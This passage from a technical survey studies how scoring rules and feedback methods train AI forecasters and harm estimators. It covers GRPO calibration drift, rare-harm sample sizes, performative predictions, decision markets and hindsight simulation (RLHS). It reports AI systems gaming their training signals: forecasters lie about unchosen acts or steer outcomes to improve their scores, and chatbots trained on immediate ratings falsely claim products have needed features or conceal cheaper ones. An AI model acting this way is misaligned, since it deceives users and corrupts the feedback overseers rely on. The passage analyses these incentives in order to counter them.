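In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) traced the drift to that division. All forecasts in a group are about the same event, so they share its outcome. If most of the forecast probabilities are low, the scores differ little when the event doesn't happen and a lot when it does. Dividing by the spread of the scores therefore gives less weight to the surprising outcome, which is the one that would correct an overconfident forecaster.

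Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, give a general formula for large groups. The update steers the forecaster towards a distorted target, in which the true probability of each outcome is divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores under that outcome. For a yes-or-no event with true probability *p*, and forecasts clustered closely around *q*, this works out to

target odds = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *q*/(1 − *q*)

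This holds for any smooth proper scoring rule, because the slopes in Tan and colleagues' condition make the two spreads proportional to 1 − *q* and *q*. If the true probability is 30% and the forecasts start out honest, the update's target is 15.5%. Once the forecasts reach 15.5%, the target falls to 7.3%, and it keeps falling towards zero. The same happens for every event that is less likely than not, which includes nearly every harm an estimator would have to forecast.

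Bereket and Leskovec observed this in a small artificial task with 20 categories of question, each with a known probability. The model could state any probability from 1% to 99%, but after training with plain GRPO it stated 1% for every category below one half and 99% for every category above. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They found the same pattern when a 4-billion-parameter language model predicted the results of gene experiments, with an error of 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy hardly differed, so a trainer who monitored only accuracy would miss the problem. These experiments used a logarithmic score, but Ye and colleagues found that the division also made forecasts too extreme under the Brier score. In theory, the division can instead flatten forecasts when there are more than two possible outcomes.

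Dropping the division doesn't remove every cause of drift. If a model sees one question many times, always with the same outcome, the forecast that scores best on that question is 0 or 1. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats such forecasts as a sign that the model isn't searching or reasoning properly. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single outcome can lead a model to rationalize it. One defence is to make a single pass over the data, as Turtel and colleagues did. Lee and colleagues suggest stopping training early.

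Lee and colleagues also propose using market prices alongside outcomes, for example by penalizing the model when its forecast differs from the price. They argue that prices are better training labels when similar events are few, and outcomes are better when they are many. By that argument, training on rare harms requires something like a price, which would probably have to be an expert estimate. Even rough estimates could be useful. An expert who puts a 0.1% risk at 0.2% is off by 0.1 percentage points, which is about the typical error in an average of 1,000 outcomes.

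### What realized outcomes would teach about harm

None of these experiments trained a model to forecast the harm its own acts might cause. A trainer who used the method for that purpose would still need data on realized harms, but would use it to train the estimator rather than to score the act.

A risk estimator trained on real outcomes can learn from records of other agents' accidents or human administrators' mistakes, whereas an outcome reward teaches the actor only through harms it causes itself. The estimator can also learn from a loss discovered a year later, although by then the actor will have spent a year training on the old estimate. It still can't be scored on acts the actor refuses to carry out, because they have no outcome.

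Rarity remains a serious difficulty. Suppose one forecaster always states 0 and another correctly states *p*. When no harm occurs, the first scores better by *p*². When harm occurs, the second scores better by 2*p* − *p*². On average, the correct forecaster is ahead by

*p*(2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*²

The difference between their scores takes two values that are 2*p* apart, so its standard deviation is 2*p*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). Over *n* independent cases, the standard error of the average difference is this figure divided by √*n*. For the expected lead to equal *z* standard errors, the number of cases must be

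*n* = 4*z*²(1 − *p*)/*p*

The table uses *z* = 2, a common threshold for distinguishing a real difference from chance.

| True probability of harm | Cases needed | Harms expected among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 | 13 |
| 2% | 784 | 16 |
| 0.1% | about 16,000 | 16 |
| 0.01% | about 160,000 | 16 |

At FutureWorld's rate of roughly 320 resolved questions a day, 16,000 cases would take about 50 days. The 16 harms are a bigger problem than the delay. A developer may be able to accept them if each is a failed software update, but not if each is the loss of a hospital's records. Smaller errors take longer to detect. If the true risk is 0.1%, it takes about 64,000 cases to expose a forecaster that states half the risk.

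A logarithmic score reduces the 64,000 only to about 52,000. In theory, it does much better against a forecaster that reports exactly 0, because the first harm brings an infinite penalty. But training needs finite rewards. In the runs where Ye and colleagues used a logarithmic score, they raised the probability given to the outcome that occurred to 0.1% if it was lower. With that floor, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting zero for any true risk below about 0.27%.

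Scoring several forecasts against each outcome doesn't solve the problem either. Ye and colleagues had an agent forecast the same events on different dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. On one test set, this improved the Brier score from 0.668 with one date per event to 0.626. (These scores sum the squared errors over all possible answers, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones.) But forecasts of the same event share its outcome, so four forecasts of a migration that ended well still provide no example of a loss.

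Strong effects were rare in Bereket and Leskovec's gene data, so for simplicity they selected equal numbers of positive and negative cases. A trainer could similarly make better use of recorded harms by keeping every harmful case but only one in 100 harmless ones. A 0.1% risk would then appear in the training data as about 9%, and dividing the estimator's odds by 100 would recover the original figure. This would give the estimator a more usable range of probabilities, but it wouldn't reduce the number of harms needed.

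Splitting a rare harm into more common steps may help more. Lee and colleagues model an event as passing through an intermediate state, such as an early test that succeeds or fails before a rocket launch. Suppose a migration script fails halfway in 5% of cases, and such a failure destroys the data 2% of the time, for a total risk of 0.1%. By the formula above, checking the 5% forecast takes 304 ordinary migrations. Checking the 2% forecast takes 784 failures, which a trainer could stage on copies of the data, destroying about 16 of the copies. This works only if the trainer has identified the main routes to harm and can stage them realistically.

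### From common events to rare harms

A trainer could also teach forecasting on common events and hope that the skill carries over. Some of it does, at least between kinds of question. Han and colleagues trained agents only on yes-or-no questions, and the agents also improved on multiple-choice and numerical ones. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on real-world outcomes, which improved its Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. The trained model beat one seven times its size, both on the researchers' own questions and on questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform.

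Skill at finding evidence seems most likely to help with rare harms, because an agent can check whether a backup exists even if backups rarely matter. Ye and colleagues gave other models the articles that their agent had retrieved before and after training. The articles retrieved after training improved Brier scores by 0.011 to 0.016, even for models from other companies. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also included searching in the training, and calibration improved by 30–40% while the agent searched less. However, most of the gain that Ye and colleagues measured came from improvement at turning evidence into a probability. Given the same articles, the trained model's forecasts scored about 0.06 better than the untrained model's. It's much less clear that this ability extends to risks of 1 in 1,000.

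The training questions rarely concern such risks. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* reports a large improvement from fine-tuning, and also reports that 18.8% of comparable questions in an earlier tournament resolved "yes". Turtel and colleagues simulated bets against Polymarket prices and found that nearly all of their model's profit came from questions the market put between 40% and 60%. When the market was highly confident, the model did no better than chance. Confident markets may be hard to beat, so this result doesn't show whether the model forecasts unlikely events well or badly.

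Transfer isn't guaranteed even among common events. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) introduced a training method that rewards both accuracy and a version of the Brier score. When Ye and colleagues applied this method to their own starting model, the Brier score improved on one test set but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on the other, although the margins of error overlap. They suggest that the model searched too little when it had to find its own evidence because it had been trained with evidence supplied in advance.

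The 2026 experiments leave open whether this kind of training works for rare harms. FutureWorld filters out harmful questions, and AlphaBet's main test has only 230 events. Even Turtel and colleagues' 1,265 test questions would contain about one positive case if each had a probability of 0.1%. A more direct test would be to train a model on common events and then have it forecast a fault that computers log in large numbers, such as disk failures, for which 16,000 cases would be a small sample.

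## Forecasts that influence whether the harm occurs

A forecast that a database migration will probably lose data can change whether it does, because someone may act on the forecast. A prediction that influences its own outcome is called *performative*. Let *f*(*q*) be the probability of harm after the forecaster states a probability of *q*. The forecast is accurate only if *f*(*q*) = *q*, and such a value of *q* is called a *fixed point*.

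When a forecast affects the probability of harm, an honest forecast may not get the best Brier score. The forecaster can also improve its score by choosing a forecast that pushes that probability towards 0 or 1, where outcomes are easier to predict.

### When the accurate forecast gets the worst score

Suppose that stating a forecast *q* makes the harm occur with probability *f* = 0.2 + 0.6*q*, perhaps because a high forecast leads the operators to rush. The only accurate forecast is 50%. The expected Brier score is (*q* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*), which equals 0.2 + 0.2*q* − 0.2*q*².

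| Stated probability | Resulting probability of harm | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The accurate forecast has the worst score. The two forecasts that tie for the best score are each wrong by 20 percentage points, and one of them leads to four times as much harm as the other.

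Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied this problem with "oracle" AI in mind, which makes predictions but doesn't pursue goals of its own. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI forecasts a run with probability *q*, the actual probability is *q* − 1.5(*q* − 0.1)(*q* − 0.6)(*q* − 0.9), so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. Under the Brier score, forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected penalty of 0.09, so the score doesn't favor the one that makes a run unlikely. The AI scores even better by announcing that a run is certain, which raises the actual probability to 94.6% and reduces the expected penalty to 0.054.

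### How inaccurate the best-scoring forecast can be

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule, if *f* is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never accurate.

The error depends on the slope of *f*, which is how many percentage points the risk changes when the forecast changes by one point. For a yes-or-no outcome and the Brier score, their bound implies that the error is at most the slope times the forecast's distance from 50%. With a slope of 0.1, the forecast can be off by up to 5 points. In their simulations, the worst cases reached this limit for all slopes up to 0.5.

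An error of five points is large for a rare harm. When *f* is a straight line, a forecaster that minimizes its expected Brier score understates low risks, and it forecasts zero whenever the risk resulting from that forecast is no more than half the slope. A slope of only 0.04 is enough to make it forecast zero for a 2% risk. An actor penalized according to its own risk estimate has a similar tendency to understate risk, although here the forecaster is rewarded only for its score.

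If warnings lead people to take precautions, the slope is negative and the forecaster overstates low risks instead. With a slope of −0.1 and a fixed point at 2%, the best-scoring forecast is 6%, and the resulting risk is 1.6%. Overstating these risks is probably better than understating them, at least until people notice and start to discount the warnings.

When there are only two outcomes, a trainer who knows an upper limit on the slope can fix the problem with a different scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues showed how to build one whose best-scoring forecasts are as close to accurate as desired. However, the penalty for a given error then varies enormously with the probability. With an exponential rule of the kind they used, keeping the error within one percentage point at a slope of 0.6 makes the penalty for a small mistake near 67% about 22,000 times as large as the penalty for an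 equal mistake near 50%. They proved that every rule with this guarantee has exponentially uneven penalties. For rare harms, a trainer could put the heavy penalties near 0%, but the forecaster would then gain little from learning to distinguish a 30% risk from a 60% risk.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every *f* whose slope stays within a given limit. This matters for estimating expected harm, which often requires separate probabilities for no loss, partial loss and total loss. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random situations with five outcomes and a straight-line *f*. The average Euclidean distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

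Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, tried adding audits whose expected penalty grows with the forecast's distance from the true probability. In one of Chan's models, the probability of the event drifts part of the way from a baseline towards the forecast. The example in the table fits this model, with a baseline of 50% and a drift of 60%. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, audits restore honesty in that example once the expected penalty for stating 0% or 100% exceeds 0.05. For any baseline other than 0%, 50% or 100%, larger penalties bring the forecast closer to the truth but never make it fully honest, because the scoring rule still rewards a little manipulation.

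Chan proposes dropping the scoring rule, paying the forecaster a fixed amount and relying on the audit penalty alone, but leaves open how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. A developer could easily subtract a penalty from the training reward, but the auditor would have to know the true probability, or at least recognize when a forecast is far from it. If the auditor could do that reliably for a rare harm, there would be little need for the forecaster.

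### Whether training would find these forecasts

The results so far apply to a forecaster that chooses the forecast with the best expected score, and not every training method produces one. Suppose the trainer announces a forecast, records how often the harm follows, fits the next forecast to that frequency and repeats. In the first example, a forecast of 0% leads to harm in 20% of cases, so the next forecast is 20%. The forecasts then rise to 32%, 39.2% and on towards the accurate 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that methods of this kind reach fixed points under suitable conditions, because each update treats the observed outcomes as given. If there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one training reaches. In the bank example, training ends at 10% if the first forecast is below 60%, and at 90% if it is above.

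Reinforcement learning is more likely to teach a model to influence the outcomes it forecasts. If people act on a sampled forecast and the trainer rewards it according to what happens next, training reinforces forecasts that made the outcome easier to predict, whether or not the model intends to influence it. This is a reason to fit a harm estimator to recorded outcomes instead of rewarding it for the results of its own forecasts.

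Training a model only on historical records may not be enough. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists several other ways that performative forecasts can arise. For example, the model might start to exploit its influence once deployed, or a developer might keep whichever models score best in use.

### Why refused acts leave no outcome

Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. In Hudson's example, an intensive-care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Patients of a certain type have a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. A forecast of 90% triggers the extra care, which lowers their risk to 20%, while a forecast of 20% leaves their risk at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which means these patients don't get the extra care and more of them die. Its expected Brier score is 0.13, compared with 0.41 for a forecast just above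 the threshold.

The unit could instead ask for a *conditional forecast*, which gives a separate probability of harm for each possible act, such as 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Both numbers can be accurate at once. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proved that an accurate conditional forecast always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the act, with no hidden common cause of both.

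But each patient either receives the extra care or doesn't, so only one of the two forecasts can be checked against an outcome. Likewise, if an agent backs up a database before migrating it, nobody finds out whether that migration would have lost data without the backup.

When forecasts influence which act is taken, a forecaster can improve its expected score by lying. Suppose one act has a 30% risk of harm, another has a 95% risk, and the decision-maker takes whichever has the lower forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes the 30% act and the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the forecaster instead states 99% for the safer act and 95% for the other, the decision-maker takes the worse act and the expected score improves to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The false 99% is never scored because nobody takes the safer act.

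Othman and Sandholm first formalized the problem in 2010. As Hudson explains, they proved that if the decision-maker always takes the act with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee both honest forecasts and the right choice. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the trainer doesn't have to specify which outcomes are good or bad.

The danger is smaller for rare harms than this example suggests. With two acts and the Brier score, the forecaster gains by steering the decision towards the riskier act only if the two risks add up to more than 100%. In the migration example, the risk is 0% with the backup and 2% without it, so the safer act is more predictable. A forecaster optimizing for its score would then exaggerate the risk of skipping the backup, even when the time saved was worth the risk.

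Missing outcomes are also a problem when the forecaster is honest. If an estimator wrongly gives a harmless script a 10% risk and the agent always refuses to run it, no outcome can correct the estimate. If it wrongly gives a dangerous script a 0.1% risk, the agent runs it and the harm eventually reveals the mistake. Overestimates therefore tend to last longer than underestimates, although they do less damage.

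### Taking every act some of the time

One remedy is to give every act at least a small chance of being taken. Chen, Kash and colleagues proved in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011) that this is both necessary and sufficient for strictly honest forecasts in a *decision market*, where several experts in turn revise the forecasts that a decision depends on. The market divides each score by the probability of the act that was taken. If an act with a 1% chance is taken, its score is multiplied by 100, so each act contributes equally on average and the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the choice. In the example above, an honest forecaster's expected penalty is 0.21 + 0.0475 whichever act the decision-maker favours.

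The drawback is that the decision-maker must sometimes take an act it believes to be dangerous. Lowering the probability of taking that act reduces the danger but makes the scores more extreme. Chen and colleagues proved that the market's maximum possible payout grows without limit as the probability of any act approaches zero. Smaller probabilities also require more data. In the earlier calculation, telling a 2% risk from no risk took 784 cases. If the agent skips the backup in only 1% of migrations, collecting those cases takes 78,400 migrations, and about 16 of them lose the database.

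### Paying for good results

A trainer can also drop the symmetry and reward the forecaster more when the outcome is better. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer considered an expert who recommends an act and predicts its result. An expert paid according to a Brier score prefers an act that is certain to end badly to a much better act whose result is uncertain. They proved that every rule that avoids this problem amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. If the price rises with each additional share, the expert buys until the next share would cost more than it is expected to pay out, so the number of shares bought reveals the act's expected value.

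This gives the expert the right motive, but it brings back the outcome reward and its dependence on luck. The trainer also learns less about the risk. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that such a rule can strictly reward honesty only about the expected value of the recommended act, not about the probability of a particular outcome. A 2% risk of losing 100 and a 20% risk of losing 10 have the same expected harm, so the expert has no incentive to say which one applies.

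Boeken and colleagues found a way to recover the probabilities. If the trainer knows that the expected values of any two acts differ by at least some minimum, it can add a Brier score too small to outweigh that difference. In the migration example, results range from −99 to 1 and the two acts' expected values differ by 1.8, so the Brier score can contribute at most 1.8% of the full range. The standard deviation of the result after skipping the backup is 14% of that range, so luck would largely obscure the signal for honest forecasting.

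### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's own remedy, proposed in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), uses two or more forecasters. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others. Steering towards a predictable act raises everyone's score equally, so it gives no forecaster an advantage.

Suppose two acts have true risks of 30% and 95%, and both forecasters state 99% for the safer act and 95% for the riskier one. The decision-maker takes the riskier act, and both forecasters get a net score of 0. Now suppose one forecaster switches to an honest 30% for the safer act. If the decision-maker goes by the lowest forecast for each act, it takes the safer act instead, and the honest forecaster beats its rival by (0.99 − 0.30)² ≈ 0.48 on average. Hudson proved that every equilibrium (a set of forecasts that no forecaster can improve on alone) under this arrangement leads to the best act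 and an honest forecast for it, and that among symmetric rules only this kind of zero-sum scoring can do so. The decision-maker can also get honest forecasts for other acts by randomizing, but only among acts it would be willing to take, so it never has to try a catastrophic one.

If the decision-maker relies on the lowest risk forecast, one forecaster's mistake can make a dangerous act look safe. Hudson proved that averaging the forecasts also works when there are two forecasters and the decision-maker ranks acts by expected value.

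The proofs rely heavily on the assumption that all forecasters have the same information. Chen and colleagues describe a market that puts two developers' chances of finishing a project on time at 60% and 80%. An expert believes the true figures are 70% and 80%, and is paid for improving on the market's forecast. Since only the first figure can be improved, the expert gains by understating the second developer's chances so that the manager hires the first. Zero-sum scoring similarly rewards a forecaster for beating another forecast. A forecaster that knows more than its rivals about one act would gain by getting that act chosen, even if it was the more dangerous one.

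Hudson tested the method in an artificial environment with eight acts and eight outcomes, where training explicitly rewarded models for influencing the choice. Under ordinary scoring, forecasts for the chosen act became more accurate, but accuracy across all acts improved early and then declined. The decision-maker's results also stopped improving sooner than under zero-sum scoring, which avoided both problems. The method still worked when the competing forecasts came from a single model with parts of its network randomly switched off, which gave the forecasts slightly different information. However, none of the outcomes represented harm, and the differences in information were probably much smaller than those between separately trained models.

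Comparing forecasts in this way takes little extra work, because Dr. GRPO's comparison within a group already equals Hudson's score up to a constant factor. If a trainer scores several forecasts for one decision against the same outcome, as FutureWorld does with its four attempts at each question, much of the incentive to steer the outcome should cancel out. This protection disappears if each attempt leads to its own act and outcome.

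### Scoring two outcomes of the same act

The forecaster gains by steering only because the expected Brier score includes the term *p*(1 − *p*), which is smallest when the outcome is easy to predict. Boeken and colleagues showed how to remove this term when the same act produces at least two independent outcomes. With exactly two outcomes, *h*₁ and *h*₂, each coded 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, their formula simplifies to

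penalty = (*h*₁ − *q*)(*h*₂ − *q*)

The average of each factor is *p* − *q*. Because the outcomes are independent, the average of the product is (*p* − *q*)², which is zero for an accurate forecast however unpredictable the harm is. In the example where the risk is 0.2 + 0.6*q*, the accurate forecast of 50% has an expected penalty of 0, while forecasts of 0% and 100% each have an expected penalty of 0.04. In the choice between the 30% and 95% risks, the forecaster no longer gains by steering towards the riskier act, but it isn't penalized for doing so either, because its false forecast for the safer act still goes unscored.

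The method is more practical for routine migrations than for one-off decisions because it needs two outcomes of the same act under the same forecast. The outcomes must also be independent once the risk is fixed. If one faulty script runs on two databases and destroys either both or neither, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are always equal, and the penalty becomes the ordinary Brier score again.

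## Showing evaluators simulated consequences before they give feedback

An AI system can also distort someone else's forecast about it. Chatbot developers often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. If a customer asks a chatbot which television to buy and rates the advice immediately, the rating is partly a forecast, because the customer hasn't seen the television yet. Most of the information behind that forecast came from the chatbot, so it can get a higher rating by giving better advice or by making bad advice sound better.

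To remove the second option, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed showing the evaluator a simulated consequence of the advice before asking for feedback, a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). Their main experiments measured whether shoppers got the product they needed, not whether anyone came to harm.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues define the *hindsight value* of a course of events as the sum of how good each state and act in it was for the user, with later ones counting less. Nobody knows this sum when the conversation ends, so feedback at that point has to rely on an expectation. The *foresight value* is the expectation under the beliefs that the user holds after the conversation. The *expected hindsight value* is the expectation under the beliefs of a world model. For a single decision, they come to:

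foresight value = sum over acts of P(act | advice) × the value the user expects from the act after hearing the advice

expected hindsight value = sum over acts of P(act | advice) × the value of the act according to the world model

In both formulas, the advice affects how likely the user is to take each act, which is the point of advice. Only in the foresight value does it also affect how good each act looks. (An overseer who approves a step after thinking ahead is giving a foresight value too.)

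Suppose a chatbot advises the administrator who has to migrate the database. If it falsely claims that skipping the backup is safe, the administrator skips it and expects a value of 1. If it recommends the backup, the administrator makes one and expects 0.8. Immediate feedback therefore favours the false claim. With an accurate world model, the simulated value of skipping the backup is its true value, −1, so feedback in hindsight favours the honest advice.

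This only works if the world model's input excludes the chatbot's claims. When the world model is a language model, Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of its prompt. The prompt then includes the fact that the administrator skipped the backup, but not the chatbot's assurance that this was safe.

They also proved a result about how far ahead the simulation has to run. Suppose the value of each step lies within a range of width *R*, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. A comparison of two policies over *N* steps then differs from a comparison over the whole future by at most

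γ^(*N*+1) × *R*/(1 − γ)

With values between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the error could be as large as 6.3 after 10 steps, but it is below 0.1 after 50. The theorem extends this to an evaluator who usually prefers the better of two outcomes, and more reliably so when the difference is large. With a long enough simulation, this evaluator's chance of preferring one outcome to the other comes as close as desired to what it would be if they could see the whole future.

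The bound accounts only for consequences that arrive after the simulation stops, not for mistakes within the simulation. The claim that RLHS tolerates an inaccurate world model therefore depends on the argument about independence, not on the theorem.

### From advice to training

In the main experiments, a chatbot advises the customers of an online shop. The chatbot can see each product's price and features, although some listings leave a feature out. Each customer has one essential requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and has to ask the chatbot which products meet it.

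A much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays the customer. It talks to the chatbots of two shops and decides whether to buy one of three products. The simulation then reveals the outcome, for example that the new television lacks 8K resolution. The simulated customer uses both the conversation and the outcome to pick the shop that gave the more satisfying service. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each chatbot model and used 10,000 for training.

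They tested two amounts of hindsight. *Partial hindsight* gives the customer limited information, such as whether the purchased product meets the requirement, while *oracle hindsight* gives the full information. For comparison, they also trained chatbots on immediate feedback, where the customer chooses between the shops without seeing any outcome.

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, both small open models. One training method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), adjusts the chatbot directly to fit the comparisons. The other, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), first fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the chatbot on that model's scores for new answers.

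### Higher ratings for worse purchases

Liang and colleagues scored how well a customer actually did, calling this measure *true utility*. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a product with the feature scores 1 if the customer doesn't care about price. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. They rescaled satisfaction ratings to the same range, −1 to 1.

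Liang and colleagues give these results for Llama-2-7B:

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |

During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell sharply. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought a product that lacked the feature they needed, and these customers were almost perfectly satisfied. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction and utility rose together. Most of the improvement came from partial hindsight, and full information added only 0.05 or 0.06.

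Immediate feedback did significantly more damage with PPO than with DPO. A likely reason is that PPO keeps generating new answers and reinforcing those the reward model overrates, whereas DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

In one pair of conversations, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Two of the three televisions available have 8K, at $1,860 and $1,438, and the listing for the third, at $1,010, doesn't give a resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claims that the $1,010 television has 8K, and the customer buys it. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommends the $1,438 one.

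Liang and colleagues later added restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In the version published in July 2026, they report that simulated hindsight worked substantially better than immediate feedback across the three settings. They also found some transfer to unrelated tests. On the hallucination tests in TrustLLM, a general benchmark, Llama-3-8B's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after training with simulated hindsight and fell to 0.43 after training on immediate feedback.

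### Testing the chatbots on people

To check that the result didn't depend on simulated customers, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online. Each person shopped in one of ten scenarios with a version of Llama-3-8B trained by DPO on feedback given either immediately or with partial hindsight. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, and the regret rate was calculated from those choices.

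| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. Their first ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback. The first ratings of that second chatbot were therefore nearly useless for judging whether its advice was good.

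The difference in true utility is highly significant (*p* = 4 × 10⁻⁸), but the calculation seems to treat all 200 people as independent. The chatbots' answers were written in advance, so everyone in a scenario who asked the same chatbot the same question got the same reply. The result therefore depends on ten sets of answers from each chatbot. False claims appeared in eight of the ten sets from the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and in none from the other, which is still a large difference. The participants were also shopping with imaginary money, and they learned how their choices turned out by reading a message on a screen.

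Another study compared the simulated customer with real people. For each of ten scenarios, 30 people chose between two shops, and the simulated customer agreed with the majority every time. It also matched 95% of people's actions. These results are encouraging, but ten scenarios are too few to rule out a true rate of agreement with the majority as low as about 74%.

Shoppers with one stated requirement are also unusually easy to simulate. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) notes that a description of a user can look reasonable and still lack the information needed to reproduce that user's behaviour. Its method runs the simulated user, compares the result with a real conversation and revises the description where they differ. A simulation of an administrator under pressure to finish a migration would probably need that kind of checking more than a simulation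 of a shopper does.

### One simulated outcome is still luck

The shopping experiments show that hindsight can remove a reason to mislead the evaluator. They show much less about luck, because a product's features mostly determine the outcome once the customer has chosen. A single simulated migration without a backup would usually end well, so the chatbot would still be rewarded for reckless advice.

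*Prospective Hindsight* (2026) points out that training methods that learn only from an act's consequences have a similar limitation. They penalize a failure the agent foresaw as much as one it didn't.

A simulator can repeat a decision as often as necessary without causing real harm, so the training data can include harms that nobody could allow even once in real training. Averaging a simulated outcome reward over many runs turns it into an ex ante reward. In theory, RLHS optimizes for this average, because its training repeatedly samples a possible state of the world and simulates what follows.

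That doesn't work if the evaluator gives only a preference between two outcomes, as in the shopping experiments. Suppose the evaluator compares one simulated migration with a backup and one without. In 98% of these comparisons the data survives both times, and the evaluator prefers the faster migration, which skipped the backup. In the other 2% the data is lost without the backup, so the evaluator prefers the migration that made one, but this preference has the same weight as any other, however bad the loss. Training on these preferences would favour skipping the backup, and collecting more of them wouldn't help. Training would favour making the backup only if the evaluator barely cared about speed, preferring the faster of two successful migrations less than about 51% of the time.

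The simulated outcomes therefore have to be averaged before the evaluator compares the options. For example, the evaluator could see that 20 of 1,000 simulated migrations without a backup lost the data, and compare that with the figure for migrations with a backup.

Ratings have a similar problem when the scale is too short to represent a loss a hundred times as bad as a successful migration is good. Suppose an evaluator using a 1-to-5 scale gives a fast migration a 5, a slow one a 4 and a lost database a 1. Skipping the backup then averages 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 4.92, which is higher than the 4 for making the backup.

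A version of RLHS for risk could instead have the simulator estimate how often each kind of outcome follows the act, and have the evaluator judge the severity of each kind once, in hindsight, on a scale with no lower limit. Weighting the severities by these frequencies would give the expected harm. The evaluator would no longer have to forecast anything and would need to judge a rare outcome only once, though the simulator would still have to estimate its probability.

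### When the simulator leaves out the harm

Liang and colleagues argue that RLHS works even with an inaccurate world model. They reason that as long as the world model's mistakes don't depend on the chatbot's output, the chatbot has no incentive to manipulate them. Under that condition, the chatbot can't make the world model rate an act more highly, but it can still steer the user towards acts that the world model already overrates.

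Suppose the simulator represents how long a migration takes but can't represent lost data. Every simulated migration without a backup then ends well, with a value of 1, compared with 0.8 for a migration with a backup. These are the same values that the deceived administrator expected under immediate feedback. The chatbot therefore gets a higher reward for recommending that the administrator skip the backup, even if it doesn't lie. Any system that optimizes against an inaccurate predictor faces this problem.

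Independence limits the damage. If the simulator's value for every act is within ε of the truth, the act it ranks highest is at most 2ε worse than the best one. Immediate feedback has no such limit, because a chatbot can raise the user's expectations as far as the user will believe it. ε may well be small for a shopping simulator, but a single omission makes it large when the harm is rare and serious. Leaving out a 2% chance of losing 100 creates an error of 2, which is enough to reverse the choice because the two routes differ by only 1.8.

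Leaving a consequence out of the simulation can also bring back the incentive to mislead. The evaluator in RLHS sees both the conversation and the simulated outcome, and relies on the conversation for anything the simulation doesn't show. If an administrator sees that the migration finished quickly but not what state the data is in, a reassuring remark about the data can still improve the feedback.

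Something like this happened in a shopping conversation that Liang and colleagues present as a failure. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight claimed that only the $950 one was suitable, and the customer bought it. The purchase met the requirement, so its true utility was 770/950, or about 0.81. The $770 dishwasher would have scored 1. Partial hindsight doesn't cover products the customer doesn't buy, so the simulated customers in training couldn't discover this kind of omission. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices.

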